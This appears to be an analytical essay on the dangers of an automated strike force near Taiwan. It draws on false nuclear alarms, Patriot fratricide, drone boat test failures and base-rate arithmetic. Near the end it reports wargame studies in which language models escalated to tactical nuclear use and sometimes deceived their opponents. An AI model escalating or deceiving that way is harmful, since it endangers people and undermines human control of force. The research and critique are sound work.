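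Several kinds of fault could cause a false trigger, and a check that catches one may miss another.

| Kind of fault | What it might look like near Taiwan |
|---|---|
| Failed hardware | A damaged chip changes the count of landing ships from 4 to 44 |
| Wrong data in a live system | Engineers testing an update send a simulated invasion to drones on patrol |
| Readings the designers did not foresee | In unusual weather, radar echoes from the sea look like a line of ships |
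| Classification error | The software identifies a group of ferries as landing ships |
| Hostile interference | Somebody broadcasts false ship positions |
| Automated systems reacting to each other | American and Chinese drones answer each other's moves until one of them fires |

Warning systems often produce false indications. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, a report by two US senators (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), gives figures for NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command that watches for missiles. Between January 1979 and June 1980, duty officers held 3,703 routine conferences about harmless readings and changes to the sensors. They held another 147, or about two a week, to assess possible threats to North America. More senior officers joined them in four cases, but none reached the final stage, a conference that includes the president. NORAD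 staff estimated that a computer or communications fault produced false information two or three times a year.

### A simulated attack on live screens

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the Pentagon and the headquarters of the nuclear bomber force showed a mass Soviet missile attack. Ten fighters took off, and the president's airborne command post took off without him. The alert lasted six minutes, according to Borning's *Computer System Reliability and Nuclear War* (1987). The Union of Concerned Scientists writes that the alert ended when satellite data did not confirm any missiles.

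The false alert began when NORAD was testing software that simulated an attack, and the simulation passed into the live warning display. Newspapers reported that somebody had loaded a training tape by mistake, which the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls a distortion. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce the exact failure. NORAD had previously asked for separate computers for such tests but had not received the money. After the alert it got a separate $16 million test centre, according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) by GAO, the audit office of Congress.

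Whether a weapon that had cut contact with its commanders would have struck depends on where it got its data. If it had relied on NORAD's processed data, it would have received signs of a complete and plausible attack, because the simulation was designed to look like one. More satellites and radars would not have helped if all their readings passed through the same computer. A weapon that took readings directly from the satellites and radars, and fired only if both showed an attack, would not have fired.

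Direct readings can also be false. Four months later, a simulated target was recorded as real during tests at a new radar site that was not yet operational, according to a memo in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *False Events* (1980).

### The 46-cent chip

At 2:26 a.m. Washington time on 3 June 1980, a screen at Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled US nuclear bombers and land-based missiles, showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States. Eighteen seconds later it showed more. SAC telephoned NORAD, whose staff saw no launches. SAC's duty controller still sent the bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines, so they could escape if the attack was real. The screen cleared, then showed land-based missiles. Soon afterwards the Pentagon's display showed submarine-launched missiles as well.

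Within minutes, officers at all the command posts concluded that the data were false. The satellites and radars had detected nothing, the numbers followed no pattern that made sense for an attack, and different command posts were seeing different attacks. Borning writes that the alert ended after three minutes and 12 seconds.

The fault was in the equipment that assembled NORAD's messages. NORAD constantly tested its lines by sending messages in the same format as a real warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. A 46-cent chip began randomly replacing some of the zeros with twos. The messages lacked a standard error check, in which the sender calculates a short number from the message and the receiver repeats the calculation. If a digit has changed on the way, the two results will almost certainly differ. NORAD added such a check and changed the test messages so that they no longer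 looked like warnings.

Engineers had left the system unchanged, hoping to see the fault again. It recurred on 6 June, and bomber crews started their engines a second time. In July, however, Defense Secretary Harold Brown told President Carter that NORAD could not make the suspected circuit fail again in tests.

During one of these alerts, President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, may have come within a minute of waking him. Robert Gates, a former CIA director, wrote that Brzezinski received a call at three in the morning about 250 Soviet missiles, then another raising the number to 2,200. Brzezinski was about to call Carter when he learned that other warning systems showed nothing. The National Security Archive dates this to November 1979, while Kimball (2019) dates it to June 1980. The hour and the figure of 2,200, made up of twos and zeros, fit June, but Gates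 blamed exercise tapes, which fits November.

An automated system that required direct confirmation from the sensors would have rejected the June warnings immediately, perhaps faster than the officers did. But somebody would have had to think of that rule beforehand. Until June 1980, SAC's duty officer had instructions to alert the bombers at any indication of attack. After that, he had instructions to compare NORAD's data with data directly from the sensors under most conditions.

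Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had not been close to nuclear war, because people had judged the data correctly. Brown likewise assured Carter that "human safeguards" would prevent any irreversible action. The political scientist Scott Sagan thought this too optimistic. If the Soviet Union had been testing missiles at the same moment, or if relations had been worse, officers might have been quicker to believe the warning.

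Sagan's point can also support automation, because a machine would apply the same trigger condition however tense the situation was. But political calm is useful evidence that a warning is false, and a machine that tracks only ships or missiles would not use that evidence.

### Moonlight and sunlight

Some false warnings come from equipment that is working properly. On 5 October 1960 the NORAD warning system reported a massive Soviet missile attack with 99.9 per cent certainty. A radar in Greenland had detected the rising moon, and nobody had considered the moon when specifying how the system should behave.

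Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite reported that a missile had taken off from Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana. Four more reports followed. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, who was in charge of a warning centre near Moscow, had about ten minutes to decide whether they were real, according to Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018). The alerts were already going automatically to the General Staff.

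Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, suggest that sunlight caused the warning. The satellite detected missiles by the infrared light from their hot exhaust. Its designers had it view the American missile fields at a shallow angle so that the atmosphere would absorb most of the sunlight reflected from below. Near the autumn equinox, however, the sun, the missile field and the satellite could line up so that high clouds reflected sunlight towards the satellite, with less air above them to absorb it. As different clouds reflected the light, the satellite reported more launches.

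Petrov judged the warning false because he expected a real American attack to involve far more than five missiles. He also said later that Soviet ground radars showed no sign of an attack. He knew the satellite system well because his main job was improving its software. The Soviet Union had put the system into service before it was fully ready.

If a weapon that had cut contact with its commanders had relied on the satellite alone, it would have launched. Its designers would more likely have required confirmation from radar, which would never have shown the false missiles. Waiting for radar would have cut the Soviet Union's warning time from roughly 30 minutes to 15. Near Taiwan, a second check would use up much less of the warning time, because ships are so slow.

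A programmer could also have turned Petrov's main reason for doubting the alarm into a rule, such as ignoring any attack of fewer than 50 missiles. The requirement for forty landing ships in the Taiwan example works the same way. But such a rule only protects against small errors, and sunlight on enough clouds could have pushed the count to 50. Nobody knows what Petrov would have done if the system had reported 50 missiles.

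### Weapons that did fire

In 2003 an American Patriot air defence system shot down the British Tornado mentioned earlier, after its software classified the plane as a missile that homes in on radar. Ten days later, on 2 April, Patriot software classified a US Navy F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. Two Patriot missiles destroyed the plane and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

The Defense Science Board (2005) found several causes. Aircraft carry a device that responds to a coded radio signal to show they are friendly, but this identification system performed very poorly. It had also done so in many training exercises, and the board was puzzled that nobody had properly fixed it. Patriot batteries ran largely automatically, and their links with other air defence units were weak, so crews had little other information to check against. An Army briefing described in Government Executive's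 *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) added that officers had trained for 12 years mainly to deal with ballistic missiles, and some of the skills they needed to track aircraft had weakened.

During about 30 days of war, Patriot batteries engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles while allied aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, or over 4,500 flights for every missile. If the software recognised every missile but also mistook one flight in 4,500 for a missile, about half of its targets would be friendly aircraft.

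The Taiwan force would have the same problem over a longer period, because it would watch ordinary shipping for years and might never see an invasion. If China invaded in 2 per cent of years, the system always detected it, and false triggers occurred in 1 per cent of years, one strike in three would be a mistake. Stronger deterrence would raise that share by making real invasions rarer. If severed contact deterred a quarter of the invasions, the chance of a real one would fall to 1.5 per cent a year and the share of mistaken strikes would rise to 40 per cent.

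Patriot's crews could stop the system, but they were judging its software largely by information from that same software. The board recommended giving operators more control and changing the displays, software and training.

On 9 March 2022 India accidentally fired a cruise missile into Pakistan. It landed about 124 kilometres inside the country, damaging some property but killing nobody. Pakistan's air force tracked the missile and did not retaliate. India publicly acknowledged the launch two days later and at first blamed a technical malfunction during routine maintenance. In August its air force said that officers had not followed standard procedures, and the government dismissed three of them.

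The launch shows that an unintended strike between two nuclear powers does not always lead to war. But it involved a single missile with no warhead, the two countries were not in a crisis, and Pakistan could see within minutes that no second missile was coming. A false trigger near Taiwan would send hundreds of armed drones against crewed ships, and Chinese commanders would see the attack continue.

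### Uncrewed boats in American tests

American tests in 2025 showed some ways uncrewed boats can fail. Reuters reported that in July a software fault caused a drone boat to stall during a Navy test off California. While officials were trying to fix it, a second drone boat from another company ran into its side, jumped over its deck and landed back in the water. A few weeks earlier, a drone boat suddenly accelerated while a support boat was towing it. The support boat capsized and its captain fell into the sea. Reuters attributed these accidents to software failures and human error, including poor communication between the boats' own systems and autonomy software supplied by other companies.

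In November 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported another failure, which occurred during a Navy exercise off California that May. More than a dozen drone boats rejected their instructions and went idle as a safety measure. They could have endangered other ships but did not attack anything.

None of these boats fired at a false target, so the accidents can't be used to estimate how often a strike system would make that mistake. Tests are also supposed to reveal faults before a weapon enters service. But the accidents show that separately built programs can fail when engineers connect them, and a force of several hundred vessels and drones from many manufacturers would have many such connections. The consequences also depend heavily on what a machine does when it cannot interpret its inputs. The idle boats stopped, but a force that had cut contact would continue its strike if the problem began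 after the trigger.

### When automated systems react to each other

Two systems can start a fight even if each one works as its designers intended. After the June 1980 alert, people worried that Soviet forces might have detected the American bombers starting their engines and raised their own alert, which American sensors could then have detected. Pentagon officials said they had seen no such reaction. Assistant Defense Secretary Thomas Ross said he was going to "duck that question" when reporters asked whether a future false alert could set off this chain.

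A simple model shows when this becomes dangerous. Suppose China raises its alert by *a* steps for each step the United States takes, and the United States answers each Chinese step with *b* steps of its own. An American false alarm worth one step comes back as another *a* × *b* steps, then (*a* × *b*)², and so on. If *a* × *b* is less than 1, the American alert eventually rises by

1/(1 − *a* × *b*)

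steps in total. If *a* and *b* are both 0.5, the total is about 1.3 steps, and the alarm dies away. If both are 0.9, it is about 5.3. If *a* × *b* is 1 or more, the alert keeps rising until somebody interrupts it. Borning makes a similar point without this formula when he describes American and Soviet nuclear forces as a single system whose parts become more tightly connected in a crisis. American engineers can measure *b* in tests, but *a* depends on Chinese software that they cannot test.

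Near Taiwan, American drones might move closer to the midpoint of the strait when Chinese ships approach it. Chinese software might respond by sending more ships to escort the first ones. If those escorts counted toward the American trigger condition, the drones' own movements could help to meet it.

The stock market had an accident of this kind on 6 May 2010, when American share prices fell sharply and recovered most of the loss within about half an hour. Regulators traced the start of this "flash crash" to a large automated sale of futures contracts, which are bets on the future level of share prices. Fast trading programs bought the contracts and sold them to one another. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. The exchange's software then paused trading in the contracts for five seconds, and prices began to recover.

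*Preventing a flash war*, from the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, uses the 2010 stock market crash as a warning about military AI. It proposes an international treaty requiring every autonomous weapon to contain a "circuit breaker". If fighting grew too quickly, measured for example by the number of combatants or the spread of the front, offensive operations on all sides would pause while surveillance continued. The commentary acknowledges that a battlefield has no central authority comparable to a stock exchange, and that an attacker might keep its operations just below the threshold. It is also sceptical about human oversight, noting that investors made the crash worse by selling in response to it.

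The exchanges cancelled many of the most extreme trades afterwards, but nobody could undo the sinking of a ship. However, ships and most drones act far more slowly than trading programs, so people could often interrupt an escalation if the weapons still accepted their orders.

### What clean tests can prove

Suppose a system has a chance *p* of striking by mistake in each trial, and each trial is independent of the others. The chance of *n* trials without a mistake is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest error rate that is still reasonably consistent with a clean record, statisticians can set this equal to 5 per cent:

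(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

If a system completes 300 trials without a mistaken strike, the upper limit on its true rate of mistaken strikes is about 1 per cent, because a higher rate would produce such a record less than 5 per cent of the time. One mistaken strike in the tests would raise the limit to about 4.7 divided by the number of trials, so engineers would need roughly 470 trials to show the same 1 per cent limit.

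With the invented numbers used earlier, the comparison between severed contact and a recall came out even at a false trigger rate of about 0.78 per cent a year. It would take about 385 years of operation without a false trigger to show, with the same confidence, that the rate was lower than that.

Drones that run the same software and watch the same sea do not fail independently, so 300 of them on patrol for one year would provide less than 300 years of evidence. A large force can also increase the danger. If any single drone could start the strike, and each had an independent chance of one in 10,000 of doing so by mistake in a year, a force of 300 would have a yearly risk of about 3 per cent. Requiring several drones to agree would reduce this risk, but much less if they all made the same mistake.

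Engineers could test the system over thousands of simulated years or on recordings of real shipping, and this would find many faults. But these tests include only situations that someone thought of or recorded. In 1960, an American early-warning radar in Greenland mistook the rising moon for a missile attack because its designers had not considered radar echoes from the moon. Each software update also weakens the evidence from earlier tests, because the new version may have new faults.

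Aviation gives the best reason for optimism. Engineers design airliners so that a catastrophic failure of any one system should occur less than once in a billion flight hours, which is too rare for tests alone to confirm. They meet this standard by analysing each part, adding backups and learning from millions of flights a year. The designers of a strike force could use the first two methods, but they would have few real invasions to learn from. Borning noted in 1987 that, as far as anyone outside the two governments knew, American and Soviet command systems had never operated while both sides were on high alert. Engineers could not create those conditions for a test.

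GAO thought that NORAD could prevent a repeat of the November 1979 and June 1980 failures, but that sensors could again report launches that had not happened, because "no system can be built to cover all exceptions". GAO testified in 1985 that false events had continued, even though NORAD had dealt with the problems behind earlier ones.

### Sensors that fail together

The usual protection against a faulty sensor is another sensor that works differently. NORAD's satellites detected the heat of a missile's engine and its radars tracked the missile itself, so sunlight that caused a false alarm on a satellite would not cause one on a radar. For the Taiwan force, designers could require that satellite radar, drone cameras and underwater microphones all detect the fleet.

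If each of two sensors gives a false alarm on one day in 1,000, and their errors are independent, both will give one on the same day about once in a million days, or 2,700 years. If one false alarm in ten instead has a cause that affects both sensors, both will be wrong about once in 10,000 days, or 27 years. A third sensor with the same weakness would barely reduce that rate, because the shared cause would affect it too.

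| | Independent errors | One error in ten has a shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| **Two sensors both wrong** | 1 day in 1,000,000 | About 1 day in 10,000 |
| **Three sensors all wrong** | 1 day in 1,000,000,000 | About 1 day in 10,000 |
| **Yearly risk with two sensors** | About 0.04% | About 3.6% |

The numbers are invented, but sensor errors often share a cause. After the 1983 false alarm, the Soviet Union apparently added a satellite that viewed the American missile fields from a very different angle. Another satellite at the original angle might have caught the same reflections. Near Taiwan, several sensors might depend on the same satellite navigation signal, or send their readings to one program that combines them. If every drone used recognition software trained on the same pictures, they could all mistake the same ferry for a landing ship.

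An enemy or a third party could deliberately create a shared cause of error. In June 2021, false public ship-tracking data showed a British destroyer and a Dutch frigate approaching the Russian naval base at Sevastopol, while webcam pictures showed both ships in port at Odesa. Nobody has publicly established who sent the data. False positions alone should not affect cameras or microphones, but an intruder in the program that combines the readings could change all of them at once. Hays (2026) warns in *On the Precipice* that replacing analogue equipment with digital in the American nuclear command system creates new openings for such attacks.

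False reports with unrelated causes can also seem to confirm one another. Borning describes an example from the night of 5 November 1956, during the Suez crisis and the Hungarian uprising. American commanders in Europe heard of unidentified jets over Turkey, 100 Soviet fighters over Syria, a British bomber shot down there, and a Soviet fleet leaving the Black Sea. The jets were a flock of swans, the fighters were part of an escort for the Syrian president, the bomber had broken down, and the fleet was on a scheduled exercise. General Andrew Goodpaster reportedly feared that the reports together might set off NATO's war plan, which then meant a massive nuclear attack on the Soviet Union.

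A president who can recall a strike is another check, but a weak one if the only evidence comes from the screens showing the false invasion. The president can also telephone Beijing, ask a ship's captain to check by eye, or find out whether anyone is running a test that day.

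## How a military exercise could start a strike

In 1979 a computer fault put a simulated attack on NORAD's live screens. A Chinese exercise could set off the Taiwan force without any such fault, if enough landing ships crossed the midpoint of the strait in training. Armies make exercises as realistic as they can, because troops learn little from unrealistic ones. The ships, routes and radio traffic may look the same for days in an exercise as in an invasion. The clearest sign of an exercise comes last, when the ships turn back.

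Attackers know this and have used exercises as cover. That is the best argument for a system that strikes before it is certain.

### Drills that hid an attack

Egypt exercised often beside the Suez Canal in 1973, and repeatedly called up reservists and sent them home. In May, Israel responded to one build-up by mobilising some of its reserves, at a cost of tens of millions of dollars, but Egypt did not attack. On 1 October Egypt began another exercise. Its commanders hid the plan to attack from most of their troops and released some reservists on 4 October, as if the exercise were winding down. The next day Israeli military intelligence still rated war as unlikely. Egypt and Syria attacked on the afternoon of 6 October.

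Israeli intelligence had seen the build-up but misjudged it, believing Egypt would not go to war without better aircraft and missiles. A machine built without this assumption might have done better in October, but if it reacted to troops massing at the canal, it would also have reacted in May, when no attack came.

Russia's build-up near Ukraine followed a similar pattern. In spring 2021 Russia massed about 100,000 troops, called this an exercise, and began withdrawing many of them in late April. It built up its forces again that autumn. In February 2022 Russian troops joined an exercise in Belarus that was due to end on 20 February. That day Belarus announced that the troops would stay, and four days later Russia invaded Ukraine. The Washington Times (2025) describes this as a "green-to-red" attack, in which forces on exercise switch to war at a set time or signal.

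American and British officials publicly predicted Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine. French military intelligence saw the same troops but thought an invasion would do Russia too much damage, as the head of France's armed forces, Thierry Burkhard, later acknowledged. The Americans also had intelligence about Russia's plans, which nobody can learn just by observing its forces.

In both cases, one build-up ended peacefully and another, months later, ended in war. An automatic system sensitive enough to detect the second build-up might well have struck during the first.

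### Able Archer 83

From 7 to 11 November 1983, NATO staffs practised the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons in an annual exercise called Able Archer. It took place mostly in headquarters, and few troops moved. In the scenario, a conventional war in Europe became a nuclear one. That year's exercise included new message formats and periods of radio silence.

Relations were already tense. Soviet fighters had shot down a Korean airliner in September, killing 269 people, and the United States was about to deploy new nuclear missiles in West Germany. During the exercise, the Soviet air force put nuclear-capable aircraft in East Germany and Poland on alert. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who secretly worked for British intelligence, said that Moscow sent KGB stations abroad an urgent message wrongly reporting that American bases had gone on alert.

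Lieutenant General Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief of the US Air Force in Europe, noticed the unusual Soviet activity and advised his commander not to raise the American alert in response. He did not know how worried the Soviets might be. In the simple model of alerts described earlier, his advice kept *b*, the American response, close to zero. A machine programmed to match any rise in Soviet readiness would have raised the alert.

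Historians disagree about how close NATO's 1983 exercise Able Archer came to starting a war. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board concluded in 1990 that the United States might have put its relations with the Soviet Union "on a hair trigger". Nate Jones, in *Able Archer 83* (2016), also takes the danger seriously. Simon Miles, in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), argues from Warsaw Pact archives that Soviet officials knew it was an exercise and never expected an attack. The CIA had likewise judged in 1984 that Soviet leaders did not see a real danger of imminent war.

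There is good evidence that Soviet forces went on alert. In a memo the State Department published in 2021, Perroots wrote that the alert had included preparations for the immediate use of nuclear weapons. The evidence that leaders in Moscow believed an attack was coming is much weaker. The alert could have happened without that belief, because a commander who thinks he is probably watching a rehearsal may still arm some aircraft in case he is wrong. He can disarm them when the exercise ends, but an automatic strike has no equivalent precaution that can be reversed.

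The Soviet Union also had a computer model, VRYAN, whose name stood for a surprise nuclear missile attack. According to the advisory board, it combined about 40,000 weighted military, political and economic factors into one number, Soviet strength as a percentage of American strength. Soviet officials considered the country safe at 60 percent and dangerously inferior below 40 percent. By 1984 the figure was reportedly about 45 percent.

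The number could fall because the Soviet economy was doing badly, even if nobody in Washington was planning a war. The model measured Soviet weakness, but its users treated the result as a guide to American intentions. Some of the wider KGB effort to detect preparations for an attack also relied on poor data. Gordievsky said that Moscow had asked officers abroad for alarming signs, so they reported signs they did not believe.

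No public document shows that VRYAN identified Able Archer as an attack. Miles also argues that the KGB's warning effort was still at an early stage in 1983. VRYAN is therefore better evidence that software can misclassify weakness as danger than that a computer nearly started a war.

### China's exercises around Taiwan

China began its current series of large exercises in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taipei. It fired 11 ballistic missiles, by Taiwan's count, and some of its exercise zones came within about 20 kilometres of the Taiwanese coast. The table gives Taiwanese officials' counts for a busy day in each major exercise since.

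| Exercise | Dates | Aircraft | Ships |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unnamed | 4–10 August 2022 | 68 | 13 |
| Joint Sword | 8–10 April 2023 | 91 | 12 |
| Joint Sword-2024A | 23–24 May 2024 | 62 | 27 |
| Joint Sword-2024B | 14 October 2024 | 153 | 26 |
| Strait Thunder-2025A | 1–2 April 2025 | 76 | 19 |
| Justice Mission 2025 | 29–30 December 2025 | 130 | 22 |
| Unannounced | Late October to mid-November 2026 | 49 | Over 100 |

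The ship counts are not fully comparable. Those from October 2024 onwards include coast guard vessels, and the last covers the whole western Pacific.

In its Justice Mission exercise, China rehearsed a blockade of Taiwan's main ports. Taiwanese military analysts fear that such exercises are increasingly hard to distinguish from preparations for an invasion, according to The Irish Times' *China launches live-fire drills around Taiwan, simulating blockade of key ports* (2025). China announced five exercise zones and then added more. The Maritime Executive's *China Launches Massive Naval Drill Simulating Blockade of Taiwan* (2025) reports that Taiwan's defence ministry identified an eighth that China had not announced. By Taiwan's count, ten Chinese rockets landed within 24 nautical miles (44 kilometres) of the island.

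China gave no notice of its largest deployment of 2026. On 12 October Taiwan's defence minister, Wellington Koo, judged that the latest drills would stay in waters off the Chinese coast, according to Focus Taiwan's *PLA drills not close to Taiwan* (2026). Three days later his ministry said it was watching for large exercises near Taiwan, which usually come late in the year, according to Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan watching for large-scale PLA drills as peak season nears* (2026). The number of Chinese naval, coast guard and other government vessels in the region rose from 53 on 28 October to more than 100 on 3 November, then fell to 55 by 12 November, according to Il Giornale's *Navi da guerra, pontoni d’assalto e lo spettro dell’invasione*.

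A senior Taiwanese security official called China's Pacific drills a "silent exercise" that included simulated attacks on other militaries and on cities. China said its aircraft carrier was on routine exercises aimed at no country. The Straits Times reported both statements in *China stages unannounced Pacific drills in 'silent intimidation' of Taiwan, officials say*.

Two Washington think tanks, the Institute for the Study of War and the American Enterprise Institute, thought China was rehearsing how to isolate Taiwan. They pointed to four naval task groups from three regional commands operating between Taiwan and Guam, as 聯合新聞網's *中國罕見3戰區水面兵力協同行動* reports. Yang (2026) concluded in *What China’s Recent Military Surge Was—and Wasn’t* that the surge was probably several overlapping operations rather than one coordinated exercise.

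This disagreement would be a problem for anyone building an automatic strike trigger. Engineers usually train recognition software on examples that people have labelled, and here the experts could not agree on a label even after the ships had returned home.

Analysts also disagreed about why China kept quiet about the exercise. The two think tanks suggested that China might want to make such deployments look normal, so that others would have less time to detect preparations for a real attack. According to 許, in *美國華府智庫：台灣九合一選舉前解放軍「無聲軍演」模擬孤立台灣*, Chen Shih-min, a political scientist in Taipei, thought Beijing might want to avoid embarrassing President Trump before a summit in Shenzhen. The ships' movements would have been the same under either explanation.

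Civilian activity can offer better clues. On 5 November, posts on X claimed that China had taken control of Taiwan, with an animated map that drew more than 700,000 views. The FRANCE 24 Observers' *What we know about China's military exercises around Taiwan* found that merchant ships were still coming and going. One container ship left the port of Kaohsiung on 3 November, at the height of the deployment. A system that tracked only warships would miss this evidence, and one that used social media posts might have treated the map as accurate.

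China's commanders have the same difficulty with American exercises. 世界新聞網's *解放軍可能正在「無聲」軍演 模擬孤立台灣* notes that the United States and Japan held Keen Sword from 19 to 29 October 2026, and the Malabar naval exercise with India and Australia from 5 to 12 November. If China had its own automatic strike force, the United States would have to rely on Chinese software to recognise both as exercises.

### How Taiwan prepares for a drill that becomes an attack

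Taiwan's defence ministry has planned for this danger. In December 2025 it said that if China suddenly attacks, all units are to fight under decentralised command "without waiting for orders", according to The Washington Times. In June 2026 Taiwan's forces spent five days rehearsing a rapid response in case China turned its routine pressure into a full attack, according to *Taiwan staging quick response drill against possible Chinese invasion* (Focus Taiwan, 2026). In *Amid PLA pressure, Taiwan starts drill to simulate rapid deployment* (Chung, 2026), officials said that constant Chinese operations would leave them less time to respond.

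Decentralised command and cutting contact both let a force fight without hearing from headquarters. But under decentralised command, a local commander can see whether missiles are landing and would obey an order to stop if one arrived.

The Maritime Executive writes that China could switch from exercise to war within minutes, because its forces would already be in place. That is plausible for missile strikes or a blockade, but a landing would take much longer to prepare. In ChinaTalk's *Deterring a Taiwan Invasion*, Jared McKinney of the US Air War College estimates that China would need about half a million soldiers on the island and have to land 50,000 a day. An exercise could hide the first wave, but it would be much harder to hide an operation of that size.

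The ministry's annual threat report for 2026 says that China still lacks the capability to mount an amphibious assault. The Straits Times' *Taiwan says 'unpredictable' China strengthens air and sea control nearby* (2026) says the report describes all of China's recent exercises around the island as centred on a joint blockade, which could help prepare for an invasion. The ministry also finds Beijing's decisions harder to predict since a purge of senior officers.

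Frequent exercises may also make defenders complacent, as they did in Israel in 1973. A machine has the advantage of not getting bored. But people stop reacting partly because they have learned that most exercises are not preparations for an attack, and an automatic system needs to account for this too.

### Why most alarms could be wrong

Suppose China holds 100 large exercises near Taiwan for every invasion. At two exercises a year, that is one invasion every 50 years, which matches the 2 per cent annual chance assumed earlier. Suppose also that a detector flags 99 per cent of invasions and wrongly flags 2 per cent of exercises as invasions.

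For each invasion, the detector would raise 0.99 correct alarms on average, and 100 × 0.02 = 2 false ones. The share of its alarms that are correct is

0.99/(0.99 + 2) ≈ 33%

Two out of three strikes would therefore hit an exercise, even though the detector judges 98 per cent of exercises correctly. If *x* is the share of exercises it misreads, being right in 95 per cent of its alarms requires

0.99/(0.99 + 100*x*) = 0.95

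This gives *x* ≈ 0.00052, or one mistake in about 1,900 exercises. All these figures are illustrative, and the answer depends heavily on how common exercises are. The table shows the share of alarms that would be correct.

| Exercises per invasion | Misreads 2% of exercises | Misreads 0.5% | Misreads 0.05% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 20% | 50% | 91% |
| 100 | 33% | 66% | 95% |
| 10 | 83% | 95% | 99.5% |

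China could make the detector less reliable simply by holding more exercises.

Switching the force on only in a serious crisis would improve the odds less than it seems. Supporters of an automatic strike might reply that an invasion is much more likely in a crisis, and if one large deployment in eleven then was an invasion, the bottom row of the table would apply. But China also exercises more when relations are bad. The exercises in the table followed events such as Pelosi's visit, the inauguration of President Lai Ching-te and a large American arms sale.

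If China held two exercises a year, a detector that misread 2 per cent of them would produce a false trigger in about 4 per cent of years. With the invented numbers used earlier, cutting contact was safer than keeping the ability to recall the system only if false triggers occurred in fewer than about 0.78 per cent of years. To meet that limit, the detector could misread no more than about one exercise in 260.

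Engineers could not use real exercises to show that the detector met this standard. Even a detector that correctly classified all seven Chinese exercises in the table could have a true error rate as high as 35 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level used earlier. They would need about 5,700 exercises without a mistake to show an error rate of one in 1,900.

Adding different kinds of evidence would help. Suppose the detector also required a sign, such as the movement of blood supplies to the coast, that appeared before 90 per cent of invasions but only 5 per cent of exercises. If this sign were independent of the others, about 90 per cent of alarms would be correct, but the detector would miss about 11 per cent of invasions. The signs may not be independent, however. A very realistic exercise could also include moving medical supplies, and an attacker could move them late or in secret.

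An alarm that is right one time in three is still useful if the only response is to wake the president or send an aircraft to look. RSIS's *AI and Military Decision-Making* (2026) suggests asking four things before acting on an AI warning: whether others can see the response, whether it is reversible, whether it creates commitments, and whether it narrows later choices. During Joint Sword-2024A, governments could plausibly read the exercise as political signalling, coercion, deterrence or preparation for conflict. Quietly raising readiness would have made sense under any of these readings, but a strike that nobody could stop would have made sense only if the exercise was preparation for conflict.

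RSIS also warns that sensible precautions can look threatening. Extra surveillance, for example, may seem like a search for targets. But a government can explain or reverse such precautions, and the other side has time to notice.

### How machines have behaved in simulated crises

The base-rate calculation assumes the detector's error rates are fixed. Wargames and experiments with AI give some idea of how machines behave when the other side's intentions are unclear, though none of those described here directly tested whether software could tell an exercise from an attack.

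RAND's 2020 report *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* describes a wargame with AI and autonomous systems. Players set their systems to different levels of autonomy to show resolve, which is similar to the purpose of cutting contact. According to DefenceTalk's summary, the speed of these systems led to inadvertent escalation. RAND concluded that machines would probably be worse than people at understanding human signals, especially attempts to calm a crisis. It also found that crewed systems may deter better than uncrewed ones, although replacing crewed systems with uncrewed ones might not look like a weaker commitment.

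This was one exploratory game in which people imagined how future machines would act, so it can show how a problem might arise but not how often.

For *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark*, Jensen and colleagues (2025) later tested seven large language models, the software behind chatbots, on 400 expert-written scenarios about escalation, intervention, cooperation and alliances. Gemini 1.5 Pro, Qwen2 72B and the smallest Llama model recommended significantly more escalation than GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The models often recommended more restraint for China and Russia than for the United States and Britain.

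This matters for a trigger because the choice of model, or the flag on a ship, could affect the decision even when the military facts were the same. But the models gave advice on written scenarios, which is a different task from interpreting a fleet's movements. All seven are also old by current standards.

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of rival nuclear states in 21 games. Each turn, a model assessed its opponent, predicted the opponent's next move, sent a public signal and chose an action, which could differ from the signal. The available actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

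At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 20 of the 21 games (95 per cent). No model ever accommodated its opponent or withdrew, although models sometimes reduced the level of violence. Threats led to counter-escalation more often than compliance. Conflicts escalated faster when both sides had credible reputations, the opposite of what supporters of a binding threat would hope for. GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in open-ended games but escalated sharply in games with a deadline.

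The models reasoned at length about what their opponents believed and sometimes deceived those opponents, so poor reasoning doesn't fully explain the results. But there were only 21 games, and the models had only the information in the text. They may have been imitating fiction about nuclear crises or treating the task as a game to win. The 95 per cent figure is not an estimate of the chance that such a model would start a real nuclear war.

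A model that looked cautious in tests without a time limit might behave differently in a crisis with a deadline. Engineers would need to test the force under the same pressure, and they cannot be sure they have thought of every kind of pressure it could face.

### Waiting until ships cross a line

A strike force could avoid judging intentions by waiting for an act that an exercise would not include. In Sacks's imagined blockade, that act is crossing a line that the defender declares in advance. Anyone can measure whether a ship has crossed it, and a fleet on exercise can easily stay safe by not crossing it.

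If an autonomous system is programmed to strike when forces cross a line, that line has to be one that exercises do not already cross. For decades Chinese and Taiwanese aircraft mostly stayed on their own sides of the median line in the Taiwan Strait, but Chinese aircraft now cross it routinely. On 27 November 2026 Taiwan reported 30 Chinese sorties, 26 of which crossed the line, according to ABC Color's *Taiwán detecta un repunte de la actividad militar china* (2026). In another daily count, 10 of 11 aircraft crossed it, as Shorouk News' *تايوان ترصد 11 طائرة عسكرية و8 سفن تابعة للصين حول أراضيها* reports. A system programmed ten years ago to treat a crossing as an attack would now fire almost every week.

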